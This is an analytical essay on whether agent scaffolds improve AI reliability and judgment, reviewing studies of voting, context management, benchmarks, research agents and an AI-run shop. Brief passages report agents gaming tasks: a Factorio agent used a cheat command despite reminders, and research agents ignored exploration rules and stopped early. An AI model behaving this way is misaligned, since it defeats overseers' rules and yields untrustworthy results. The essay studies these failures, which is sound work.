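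Shared errors appeared here too. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, two separate runs never went wrong on the same move. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent, especially among long and malformed answers. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers reduced these shared errors, so the scaffold removed errors that would otherwise have been attributed to the model.

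The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Each move has a single right answer, so the scaffold can compare votes exactly. Each call needs only a short description of the current position. All steps are alike and about equally easy, and the error rate didn't grow with the number of disks. Most importantly, the prompt contained the strategy, so the model never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could have produced the same moves; they chose the puzzle to study how well models carry out instructions.

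Meyerson and colleagues showed that a scaffold can make a model carry out a known procedure almost perfectly. Much office work contains such procedures, but somebody has to find the steps first, and in a legal dispute or a software design the right next step may depend on everything that came before. The researchers say the central question is whether some important problems can't be split into steps this way, or would take too much computation to split. They report promising early trials in which the model itself split up multiplications of large numbers, though multiplication also has a known procedure and a single right answer.

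### A cheaper model that became dependable

*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Naresh Jain, 2026) describes a small experiment on more ordinary work. A coding agent had to build a service that lets shoppers search for products, passes requests to an ordering system, and handles failures in specified ways. Jain used two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and ran each ten times with a simple scaffold and ten times with an improved one. The improved scaffold added machine-readable interface specifications, worked examples, and tools that tested the code against the specifications while the agent was still writing it. A run counted as a success only if the finished service passed all 178 acceptance tests, which no agent had seen.

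Luna succeeded in 3 of 10 runs with the simple scaffold and in all 10 with the improved one. Sol succeeded in all 10 with either scaffold. For Sol, the improved scaffold used about 10.5 times as many tokens, took almost three times as long and raised the cost per run from $0.41 to $2.68, without improving its test results. Luna with the improved scaffold cost $0.27 per run, a third less than Sol with the simple one.

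Luna's failures were narrow. *Harnesses pay where models vary*, a commentary on the experiment written by an AI agent (2026), reports that every rejected run passed at least 144 of the 178 tests. In one kind of failure, the service returned the wrong status code after a timeout, and in another, the program looked for a setting under a slightly wrong name. Luna could evidently write the service but kept getting details wrong. Quick, exact feedback should fix that kind of unreliability.

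The jump from 3 to 10 successes is too large to be luck, but ten successes in ten runs don't establish high reliability. A system that succeeds 80% of the time would get the same result about one time in nine. The improved scaffold's specifications and examples also gave Luna more information about how to handle failures, so some of the gain may have come from clearer instructions rather than checking. Jain also tested only one new service, and its brief was unusually detailed.

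The experiment also did not test the obvious cheap alternative of having Luna start over whenever the finished service fails the acceptance tests. At 3 successes in 10, this would take a little over three runs on average. It would work only for a team that already had 178 good tests, and writing those tests would be most of the work for many teams.

### Does reliability come with better models anyway?

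If stronger models became reliable on their own, scaffolds would matter less and waiting for them would make more sense. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) looks for this trend in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent tried each task five times, then again with reworded instructions, with deliberate tool failures and with changed data formats.

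The study scored reliability separately from accuracy, using twelve measures. These cover whether an agent gives the same result each time, whether it copes with small changes, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much harm its failures do. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Most agents coped well with tool failures and changed formats, but rewording the instructions lowered the success rate for many of them. A scaffold could exploit this by trying several wordings and comparing the results.

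Newer models give more accurate confidence estimates on average. On GAIA, however, they are no better than older models at distinguishing their successful attempts from their failed ones, and some recent models are worse. A scaffold that lets the agent decide when to retry or ask a person for help depends on this ability. Choosing among answers is also harder when no outside test exists.

These results weaken the case for simply waiting for better models, but less than the headline suggests, because the measure of consistent results is designed to ignore whether an agent usually succeeds or usually fails. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time on every task scores 0.64, the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time, though the second is far more useful.

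Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold per benchmark, as they point out, so their results don't show how much a better scaffold would have helped. A scaffold may even be able to exploit the inconsistency they found. An agent that always fails a task gets the top consistency score of 1, but retrying doesn't help. An agent that fails half the time scores 0, yet with a good verifier and five attempts it would solve the task about 97% of the time.

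## Can a scaffold keep a model on track through long tasks?

A model that can handle every kind of step in a long task can still lose track of the task as a whole. It may drop a requirement given in the first hour, repeat finished work, or build on an undetected mistake. These failures depend partly on the text the model receives at each call, which the scaffold controls, though sceptics count them among the weaknesses that scaffolding can't repair.

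### How a long run goes wrong

During a task, a model can use only its weights and the text in its context window. A long task fills the window with old tool results, error messages and abandoned attempts. The more text the window holds, the less accurately the model recalls information from it, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot". All models show this, some more mildly than others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance fell with length alone, even when the extra text was whitespace.

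During a long task, some text eventually has to be dropped from the context window, and if that includes a requirement, the model may ignore it in later work. Agents can also drift from their assigned goals, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) argues that pressure from the context can cause this.

Mistakes cause trouble because they persist. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an early error survives in a table, a half-finished edit or a plan, and how later steps reuse it as if it were correct. For example, if a database query lacks a filter, its counts come out too high, and the results the agent computes from them are wrong but consistent with each other. As the work grows, agents increasingly fix problems where they appear instead of rechecking their initial assumptions.

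### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether models fail at long tasks even when they don't have to plan or find any information. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

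When they answered without reasoning first, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have a 50% chance of reaching about turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong previous total.

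To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the history with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect in this condition. But the more errors the history contained, the worse all the models did, even the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and explain that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which is another mistake when the text is already full of them.

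Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models used thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 then stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking mode can be turned on without changing the models' weights, but it relies on earlier training that taught them to reason this way.

They also tried three remedies that a scaffold could apply to a model that doesn't think:

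- Showing the model only its most recent turns improved results significantly, and a shorter window worked better than a longer one.
- Telling the model to recheck its total before each turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the checking filled the context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. (Qwen3 with thinking on gained almost nothing from it and made arithmetic slips in the rechecking itself.)
- Taking a majority vote over several answers, at the same cost in tokens as reasoning, helped only slightly.

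The short window works here because the next turn needs only the last total. MAKER, the scaffold that solved the million-move puzzle, relied on the same property. But in a codebase or a legal case, nobody can say in advance which earlier turns are safe to drop.

It is less clear whether the newest models still self-condition. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which appeared a year later, cites Sinha and colleagues' result on thinking as earlier work, and its own experiments use the same small Qwen3 models. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They searched loosely, counting runs where an agent kept repeating a mistake or misjudged its own progress. Frontier models now usually reason before they act, so self-conditioning in the narrow sense probably matters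 less than it did. Errors in files and plans are harder to get rid of, because a model can reason afresh at every turn and still start from a wrong table.

### What each remedy keeps and loses

Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent carries on. This keeps continuity but loses whatever the summary leaves out. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that it is hard to know which details later turns will need, and that the loss is permanent unless the scaffold has stored the original text. Deleting old tool results has the same drawback.

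An agent can also write notes to a file and read them back later. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary of the company's advice, mentions an agent playing Pokémon that kept exact tallies this way over thousands of game steps, even though its context was wiped along the way. Writing itself also seems to help. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, models that wrote out a counter at each step did not lose count, whereas models that had to keep the count implicitly lost it in an earlier test over 196 dependent tool calls. However, notes contain only what the model chose to record, and they can go out of date.

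A more drastic method is to end the session and start a new one from handover files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* described such a scaffold in November 2025. According to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, the agents had lost their memory between sessions, so they left features half-built, did the same work twice or declared the project finished too early. In the new scaffold, the first session only writes a list of features and a progress file, and sets up a repository that records every version of the code. Each later session makes limited progress and leaves the code in a clean state for the next one. Anthropic still called steady progress across many context windows an open problem.

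Starting a fresh session clears the model's context completely, which compaction does not. This mattered for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which still tended to wrap up early after compaction. However, the handover has to contain everything the next session needs, and resets make the scaffold slower, more expensive and more complicated. Anthropic found that the resets had become "dead weight" with Opus 4.5.

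Opus 4.6 no longer needed its work divided into rounds. When the Anthropic engineer who built the game maker asked for a browser-based music production program, the code-writing agent worked coherently for more than two hours in one session. The whole run took about four hours and $124. The stronger model could stay coherent without the rounds, but it still benefited from the planner and the evaluator, so the engineer kept both. Without the planner, the agent attempted a less ambitious program. The evaluator caught missing functions, such as a record button that switched on and off but captured no sound.

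Subagents keep intermediate work out of the lead agent's context window. Each one starts with an empty context, may work through tens of thousands of tokens, and returns a summary of typically 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The lead agent never sees the material behind the summary, so it has little chance of catching an error in it. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a scaffold that reduces this problem by keeping each subagent's session open so the lead agent can ask follow-up questions.

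The last remedy is to save everything. Anthropic's hosted agents write each event to a log outside the program that runs them. If that program crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event. The log also keeps the original available after a bad summary. The scaffold can fetch any earlier stretch for the model to reread, but something has to trigger that lookup.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark with tasks that run for at least 12 hours, gives two measurements of how well these substitutes work, both on Claude Opus 4.8. On 17 tasks, one continuous 12-hour run reached an average of 43.0 points out of 100, while the best of six separate two-hour runs reached 36.1. Carrying files, feedback and history forward therefore added about seven points, and whatever confusion built up over 12 hours did not cancel the benefit. (Both figures use the best score so far, so a run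 that got worse after its peak kept its peak score.) On 42 tasks, a context window of a million tokens beat one of 200,000 by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, so the files and summaries available to the agent in both cases did not fully make up for the smaller window.

### Commercial scaffolds against METR's own

METR mostly measures time horizons with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop. In Triframe, before every action, one model call suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and further calls rate the proposals. In February 2026, METR compared these scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have built and tuned for their own models, to check whether the general scaffolds were holding models back. Both coding agents have far more elaborate instructions, including to-do lists for long tasks, and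 Claude Code can start subagents.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex made a detectable difference to the horizons METR measured. METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the horizons. For Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, about what we would expect if the two were equally good. For GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better. To rule out a shortage of tokens, METR raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed.

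In METR's January 2026 table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has one of 320 minutes. METR has since lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, but the increase would still be more than fourfold. A scaffold gain anywhere near that size for Opus 4.5 should have shown up in the comparison.

The comparison could have missed a smaller effect, because the confidence intervals around time horizons are very wide. METR (2026) stresses this in a later analysis and says the choice of tasks is probably the largest source of uncertainty. Claude Code and Codex are also designed mostly for interactive use, where a person checks and corrects the agent, but METR's tasks allow no human input. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, even though no user was present. The METR researcher thinks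 that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, could make both products moderately better at working without a user.

Triframe, one of the two default scaffolds used as baselines, is already elaborate, and METR's preliminary measurements suggest that each model ran on whichever default suited it better. The comparison therefore shows that two companies' best-known scaffolds added little to a decent general one. It didn't measure how much better a decent scaffold is than a bad one, or how much a scaffold designed for a particular kind of long task could add.

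### Games and research runs that last for days

The largest gain from changing the scaffold was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard scaffold of ARC Prize, which runs the test, and over 98% in one that uses OpenAI's context-management features. Huxiu's *YC最新判断：Harness比模型更重要* (2026), a Chinese press report on a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, adds that the cost fell from roughly $26,100 to $17,300.

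This seems to conflict with METR's result, but a difference between the tasks probably explains some of the conflict. A coding agent's work is saved in files, which remain even if its context is lost. An agent playing an unfamiliar game keeps what it has learned only in its context, unless the scaffold provides somewhere else to store it. But the scaffold does not work well with every model. Huxiu also reports that Prime Agent scored 95.5% on the public games with Claude Opus 5 and 25.7% with another model, Terra.

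Karten and colleagues compared Prime Agent, a scaffold that stores long inputs in a file and lets the model search them with code, with other scaffolds running the same models. On nine tests of long inputs and long tasks, Prime Agent scored higher than Claude Code on six with Opus 5 and higher than Codex on six with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly by small margins. With the open model GLM-5.2, it beat a general scaffold on eight, and on a test of collecting facts from a very long text, the score rose from 42% to 70%. The gains may have been smaller with Opus and Sol partly because their developers had trained them around the rival scaffolds. Karten and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals.

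The advantage faded in longer runs. Karten and colleagues had three models try to reduce the number of training steps a small language model needs to reach a set level of performance. One run lasted 85.5 hours. Each model worked in Prime Agent and in one other scaffold. The choice of scaffold made little difference to the final records compared with the noise between runs, though it changed how the models worked. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code.

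They also let Claude Sonnet 5 play Factorio, a game about building automated factories, for seven days. The agent used 633 subagents and completed 24 of 196 technologies. It once triggered a reset of the game world that cut its completed technologies from five to one, but it recovered and continued. Without a run of Sonnet 5 in a simpler scaffold, we can't tell how much of that persistence came from the saved state.

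Smaller scaffold changes can also help with long tasks, but perhaps only tasks of the kind used to develop the changes. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an automated search used three research tasks on system optimisation to revise the standing instructions and a few rules in Claude Code, which was running the model LongCat-2.0. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on the other tasks of the same type, with no clear gain on unrelated ones.

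### Failures that better memory does not fix

Scaffolds deal well with failures caused by missing information, such as a crash, a full context window, a lost count or an unrecorded feature. They deal less well with wrong information, which good storage can make last longer. METR saw Opus 4.5 in Claude Code make a four-step plan, realise at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submit it anyway instead of going back. The researcher wondered whether the model was reluctant to untick items on its list. In another Factorio run, the agent found a command that placed resources directly into its machines. It used this shortcut despite regular reminders not to cheat, then saved it as a reusable skill.

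A scaffold can include a checker that looks for the point where a run went wrong. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), human annotators labelled every step of 2,620 runs by frontier models in several scaffolds. None of six frontier models could reliably find the mistakes that started a failure, which were mostly errors of reasoning and planning. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models' accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of runs, although one Gemini model held up fairly well with thinking on. *PARC* (2025) credits its gains on long tasks to a scaffold with built-in self-assessment, but reports that this assessment missed several errors.

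Some choices may be impossible to check when the agent makes them. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models at forks in long tasks, where an agent must choose between several ways forward. Accuracy fell as the choice depended on work further ahead. Raising reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.2 points and raised that of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.2. The models reasoned longest at the hardest forks, which suggests that they detected the difficulty, but the deciding evidence appeared only in the later work. A scaffold can save the state at such a fork, let the agent try one way, and return it to the fork if that fails. This helps only if the agent or a checker recognises the failure before the budget runs out.

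## Can a scaffold supply judgment or abilities the model lacks?

Checks, votes and good storage help a model do reliably what it already does some of the time. A sceptic can accept this and still hold that a scaffold can't add what the model lacks, such as chemistry it never learned or the sense to drop a bad idea. Repeated attempts offer a way to test this claim for abilities. Judgment is harder to test because it matters most on tasks where nobody can quickly mark an attempt right or wrong.

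### What repeated attempts can reveal

An improved scaffold's lead in pass@k fades with more attempts if the scaffold only made existing successes more frequent (elicitation), but lasts if it made new tasks solvable (expansion). The lead can also reverse. Suppose that with a simple scaffold, a model picks at random between two approaches, one that works on 70% of tasks and one that works on the other 30%. An improved scaffold that always uses the first approach raises pass@1 from 50% to 70%. But the model can then never solve more than 70% of tasks, while with the simple scaffold it solves nearly all of them within a few attempts.

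Even a long run of failures doesn't prove that a model can't do a task. One success among many attempts helps a user only if a verifier can find it, though a developer may still want to train on it.

### Large gains at one attempt, small ones at 64

Kim and colleagues applied this test to scaffolds written by a coding agent, Claude Opus 5 in a system called Meta-Harness. The agent read the code, scores and logs of earlier scaffolds and proposed up to 40 new ones per search, while the weights of the model that did the tasks stayed fixed. Kim and colleagues compared the best scaffold with the simple one that the search started from, and with a stronger reference, usually a larger model from the same family, running in that simple scaffold.

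In three of the tests, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B received a fixed input and had to produce an answer. It had to name the criminal charges in a legal case (LawBench), list the starting chemicals of a reaction (USPTO), or diagnose a disease from a description of symptoms (Symptom2Disease). The simple scaffold put solved examples in the prompt. The optimised one built a memory from the same pool of examples and looked up what seemed relevant to each problem.

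| | GPT-OSS-20B, simple scaffold | GPT-OSS-20B, optimised scaffold | GPT-OSS-120B, simple scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, pass@1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench, pass@64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO, pass@1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| USPTO, pass@64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |
| Symptom2Disease, pass@1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Symptom2Disease, pass@64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |

On LawBench, the optimised scaffold put the small model 16 points above a model six times its size when each had a single attempt. The larger model had taken the lead by the eleventh attempt and was 4 points ahead at 64. The small model's gain from replacing its simple scaffold with the optimised one also shrank, from 25 points at one attempt to 3 at 64. With the simple scaffold, it solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. With the optimised one, it still solved 49 of those, lost 4 and added 7. The 49 shared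 cases account for 21 of the 25 points gained at one attempt, so most of the improvement came from eliciting abilities the model already had.

Even the 3 points of extra coverage (the share of tasks solved at least once) disappeared when Kim and colleagues built the memory once and reused it, instead of rebuilding it for each attempt. Coverage was then 53%, the same as with the simple scaffold. Similarly, an optimised scaffold around the 120B model raised pass@1 from 28% to 39%, while coverage went from 60% to 59%.

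On USPTO, the small model never solved 68 of the 100 reactions with the optimised scaffold, plausibly because it lacks knowledge of chemistry. But the 120B model, which is six times larger, also failed on 65 of those 68, so the extra size added little coverage. The Symptom2Disease figures at 64 attempts are close to meaningless. Kim and colleagues' calculations for random guessing imply 22 possible diagnoses, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 95% of the time. Lucky guesses are far less likely on LawBench and USPTO because their answers are open-ended.

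The optimised scaffold could make the model worse at tasks the scaffold wasn't tuned on. Kim and colleagues tried it on three other classification tests, with labelled examples from each, and found coverage at 64 attempts 6 to 11 points lower than with the simple scaffold. At least some of the drop on Banking77, which asks for the one intent behind a bank customer's message, can be traced to the scaffold's code. The scaffold chose its prompt by the number and length of the possible labels, and for Banking77 it chose one that allowed several answers separated by semicolons. That format suits legal cases with several charges, but on Banking77 the model sometimes gave two intents when the test accepted only one.

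### When the missing ability is really missing access

Scaffolds did more for coverage when the model could gather information as it worked. In HotpotQA, a question usually requires facts from two Wikipedia articles, and the scaffold determines how the model searches for them. One question depended on who had produced the film *Blow Out*, and the evidence was in the article on George Litto. With the simple scaffold, the open model Qwen3-8B used its second search to restate the original question. It never reached the article in 128 attempts, and it reported that the evidence did not mention the producer. With the optimised scaffold, the model used its second search to look up the name it had found in the first. It reached the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

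That is a true case of expansion, because more attempts with the simple scaffold would probably have kept failing. But the model needed no new skill. Qwen3-8B could already read the article and extract the answer, and both scaffolds used the same search engine. Better queries gave the model access to the evidence it needed.

Cases like this one were rare among the hard questions. After 128 attempts, coverage on hard HotpotQA questions was 71% with the simple scaffold and 71% to 73% with the optimised ones, against 78% for the larger Qwen3-32B in the simple scaffold. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 questions. If so, the optimised scaffolds gained at most one question, and the larger model led them by two or three. Such small differences would be weak evidence alone, but they persisted when Kim and colleagues tried to remove them. A search that gave more weight to hard questions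 raised pass@1 on them from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, but left coverage at 73%. They also tested all 40 candidate scaffolds from one search, and none beat the larger model on hard questions at any number of attempts. Raising the limits per attempt from 4 model calls and 2 searches to 12 of each, with more passages per search, made no clear difference to coverage over all questions.

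In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate simulated applications, and its actions change what it sees next. On the hard tasks, optimised scaffolds raised the coverage of GPT-OSS-120B from 83% to between 89% and 92%, or from 52 to 56–58 of the 63 tasks. For comparison, the same model in the simple scaffold also reached 92% when its reasoning effort was set to high instead of medium. Neither method changes the weights, so the result is more encouraging for someone with a fixed model than the comparisons with larger models. At least about half of the hard tasks that had looked out of reach could be solved by redesigning the scaffold or letting the model think for longer.

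One result clearly goes against the general pattern. On HotpotQA, GPT-OSS-20B with an optimised scaffold reached 89% coverage over all questions, while GPT-OSS-120B with the simple scaffold reached 85%. A better way of looking things up can therefore outweigh a sixfold difference in model size, at least on a mix of easy and hard questions.

Kim and colleagues also show how easily a formatting fix can be mistaken for a new ability. When asked which of two bands had formed first, Qwen3-32B correctly named Marcy Playground in a full sentence. HotpotQA's exact-match rule scored this as wrong because it accepted only the bare name. Under that rule, the 32B model scored lower than the 8B model when each had one attempt. The 32B model scored higher once Kim and colleagues counted correct answers inside longer replies. A scaffold that only told the model to answer in two words could have produced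 an impressive gain under the original rule.

### How far a scaffold carried a small model

*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold for AppWorld built around the weaknesses of Qwen3-8B, running on a single 24 GB graphics card. The plain agent often called a function without reading its documentation, then guessed at the arguments after each error message. The failed guesses filled its context until it lost its login tokens and started logging in again.

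The scaffold uses the same weights in three roles. A summariser shortens the history but copies tokens and credentials word for word. The main agent proposes the next piece of code. A corrector revises that code, seeing only the code, the relevant documentation and the latest error, so that the main agent's mistaken reasoning can't carry over.

At full precision, the agent's score rose from 5.4% to 8.9% with the scaffold, or from 9 of 168 tasks to 15. A version with its weights compressed to 4 bits went from 3.0% to 5.9%, or from 5 tasks to 10. Only the second gain is roughly a doubling, though McClendon and colleagues describe both that way, and the uncertainty intervals overlap in both cases. At full precision, every completed task came from the easiest of three levels. The compressed version completed one of the hardest tasks without the scaffold and none with it. A difference of one task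 could be chance, but McClendon and colleagues saw the corrector invent placeholder values on hard tasks for tokens from earlier steps that it couldn't see.

They also sorted the failures by cause before and after. Wrong arguments fell from 29 cases to 15, while planning errors rose from 43 to 54. They think the mechanical errors had been hiding the planning errors, because an agent that calls the functions correctly gets far enough to fail at deciding what to do. Sceptics would predict this result. But the breakdown is only suggestive, because GPT-4o did the sorting and the paper prints identical baseline counts for the full-precision and compressed models, which is very unlikely to be correct.

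The same weights have scored higher than 8.9% in another setup. McClendon and colleagues cite a study in which Qwen3-8B, without any memory component, averaged about 15% per attempt on AppWorld and solved 33% of tasks at least once in four tries. They attribute the difference to multiple attempts. That could explain the 33% but not the 15%, because making more attempts doesn't raise the average per attempt. Some other difference in the setup must have mattered more than the three-role scaffold did.

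### Good engineering, bad research

Planning errors overlap with errors of judgment, such as pursuing a poor idea or accepting weak evidence. Pass@k and failure counts don't help much when nobody can write a test for success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used expert reviewers instead. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. One question concerned the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has drifted from what is expected.

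For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls, rented GPUs and a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the data-drift paper 1, both clear rejections.

The agents could handle the engineering. They read the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the colleagues Kirgis and colleagues polled beforehand had not expected this. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the original authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. In the data-drift project, the agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. The reviewer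 called this inference "a huge leap".

OpenClaw had parts meant to supply judgment. Kirgis and colleagues had seen earlier agents commit too soon, so they added a rule that the agent must explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Another subagent, the reviewer, saw only the finished paper and a review form. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They never restarted a whole project, although they could have done so by handing the question to a subagent with an empty context.

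So the scaffold often found the weaknesses, but the agents still didn't change their approach. The reviews were partly at fault because they listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones and mostly gave a "weak reject" where the experts saw no case for acceptance. The most lenient of three outside AI reviewing tools recommended early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

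Engineers could fix some of the failures easily. Both papers ran past the nine-page limit, which would have got them rejected without review, and a short script can count pages. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and a program can keep an agent from stopping early. Kirgis and colleagues tried something like this when they repeated the data-drift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. A loop restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left, and gave it a fresh review. This fixed the early stopping, but the agent still made poor choices. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, most of it on switching between hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a real dataset, where the earlier agents had mostly relied on synthetic ones, but it again made no novel contribution.

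They had also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the OpenClaw setup using logs from pilot runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to address the main problems. More reasoning helped more than these changes did. Pilot runs of Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched off produced papers too poor to send to the experts.

The study covered only two questions and five runs, including the pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The original authors had spent months on their papers, and no human researcher attempted the questions in six days for comparison. Two general-purpose scaffolds failed to supply research judgment here, which leaves open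 what one that experienced researchers built for this purpose could do.

### A shopkeeper that gave too much away

Judgment in business includes refusing bad deals, and the results appear in the accounts. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which a Claude model runs a small shop in the company's offices. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to staff who asked, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Anthropic thought at the time that many of these mistakes came from missing scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and better business tools.

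For the second phase, the engineers added those tools. The shopkeeper could now see what it had paid for each item, look up customer records, compare suppliers in a browser and collect payment before ordering. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But the model also changed, first to Sonnet 4.0 and then to Sonnet 4.5, and the staff were growing tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic kept changing the setup, so the profits can't show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold.

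The account is more informative about which parts of the scaffold seemed to help. One of the changes Anthropic considers most effective required the shopkeeper to check the price and delivery date of a new product with its research tools before quoting them. The shopkeeper then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

Adding a manager worked less well. The engineers made a second agent, running on the same model as the shopkeeper, chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also gave money away. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable in spite of the manager, and notes that the manager shared the shopkeeper's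 blind spots. Voting among copies of one model has the same problem, because the copies share errors.

When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now, both agents were eager to sign. A staff member had to point out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The agents did worse with people who tried to fool them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*, the shop lost more than $1,000 within three weeks in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where both the shopkeeper and its manager accepted a fake board resolution.

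A later experiment separates the effect of the model from that of its instructions more cleanly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees in four copies of the same market. In two of the copies, Anthropic randomly assigned each person Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and kept everything else the same. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Some participants had told their agents to bargain hard, but this instruction had no significant effect on what they sold or paid once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices those participants had set.

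This favours the sceptics, but less than it may seem. Participants were randomly assigned a model but chose their own instructions, so the comparison between instructions is weaker evidence. Instructions about tone are also among the least promising things to put in a scaffold. The procedure in the shop made the agent look up a fact before committing, and nobody tried an equivalent in the market, such as a rule to check the going price of a used bicycle before accepting an offer.

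### Borrowing judgment from people

Those who expect scaffolding to keep helping have a good reply to much of this evidence. People can supply the judgment a model lacks by writing it into rules and tests or by making the final decision themselves, just as a manager can set the price list so that an inexperienced shop assistant sells at sensible prices.

Written rules are the easiest way for a scaffold to supply judgment, since somebody learns the lesson once and the scaffold applies it every time. But they work only while the agent follows them. In the research experiment, the agents acknowledged the rules on exploration early on and later ignored them. A rule holds better when a program enforces it, or when the agent lacks the means to break it. Anthropic never gave its shopkeeper a way to pay suppliers, so every purchase had to go through a person. Rules also cover only the situations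 people foresaw when writing them. For example, nobody had written a rule about onion futures.

Expert-written tests go further because they define a good result without prescribing how to reach it. The cheap model that became dependable at building a shopping service relied on exact specifications and examples that someone had prepared in advance. For a research paper, experts could require real data, a minimum sample size and a comparison with the best existing method. These requirements would have prevented several of the faults the reviewers found. But a paper could meet all of them and still interest nobody, and even a test that only occasionally accepts a bad result limits what repeated attempts can achieve.

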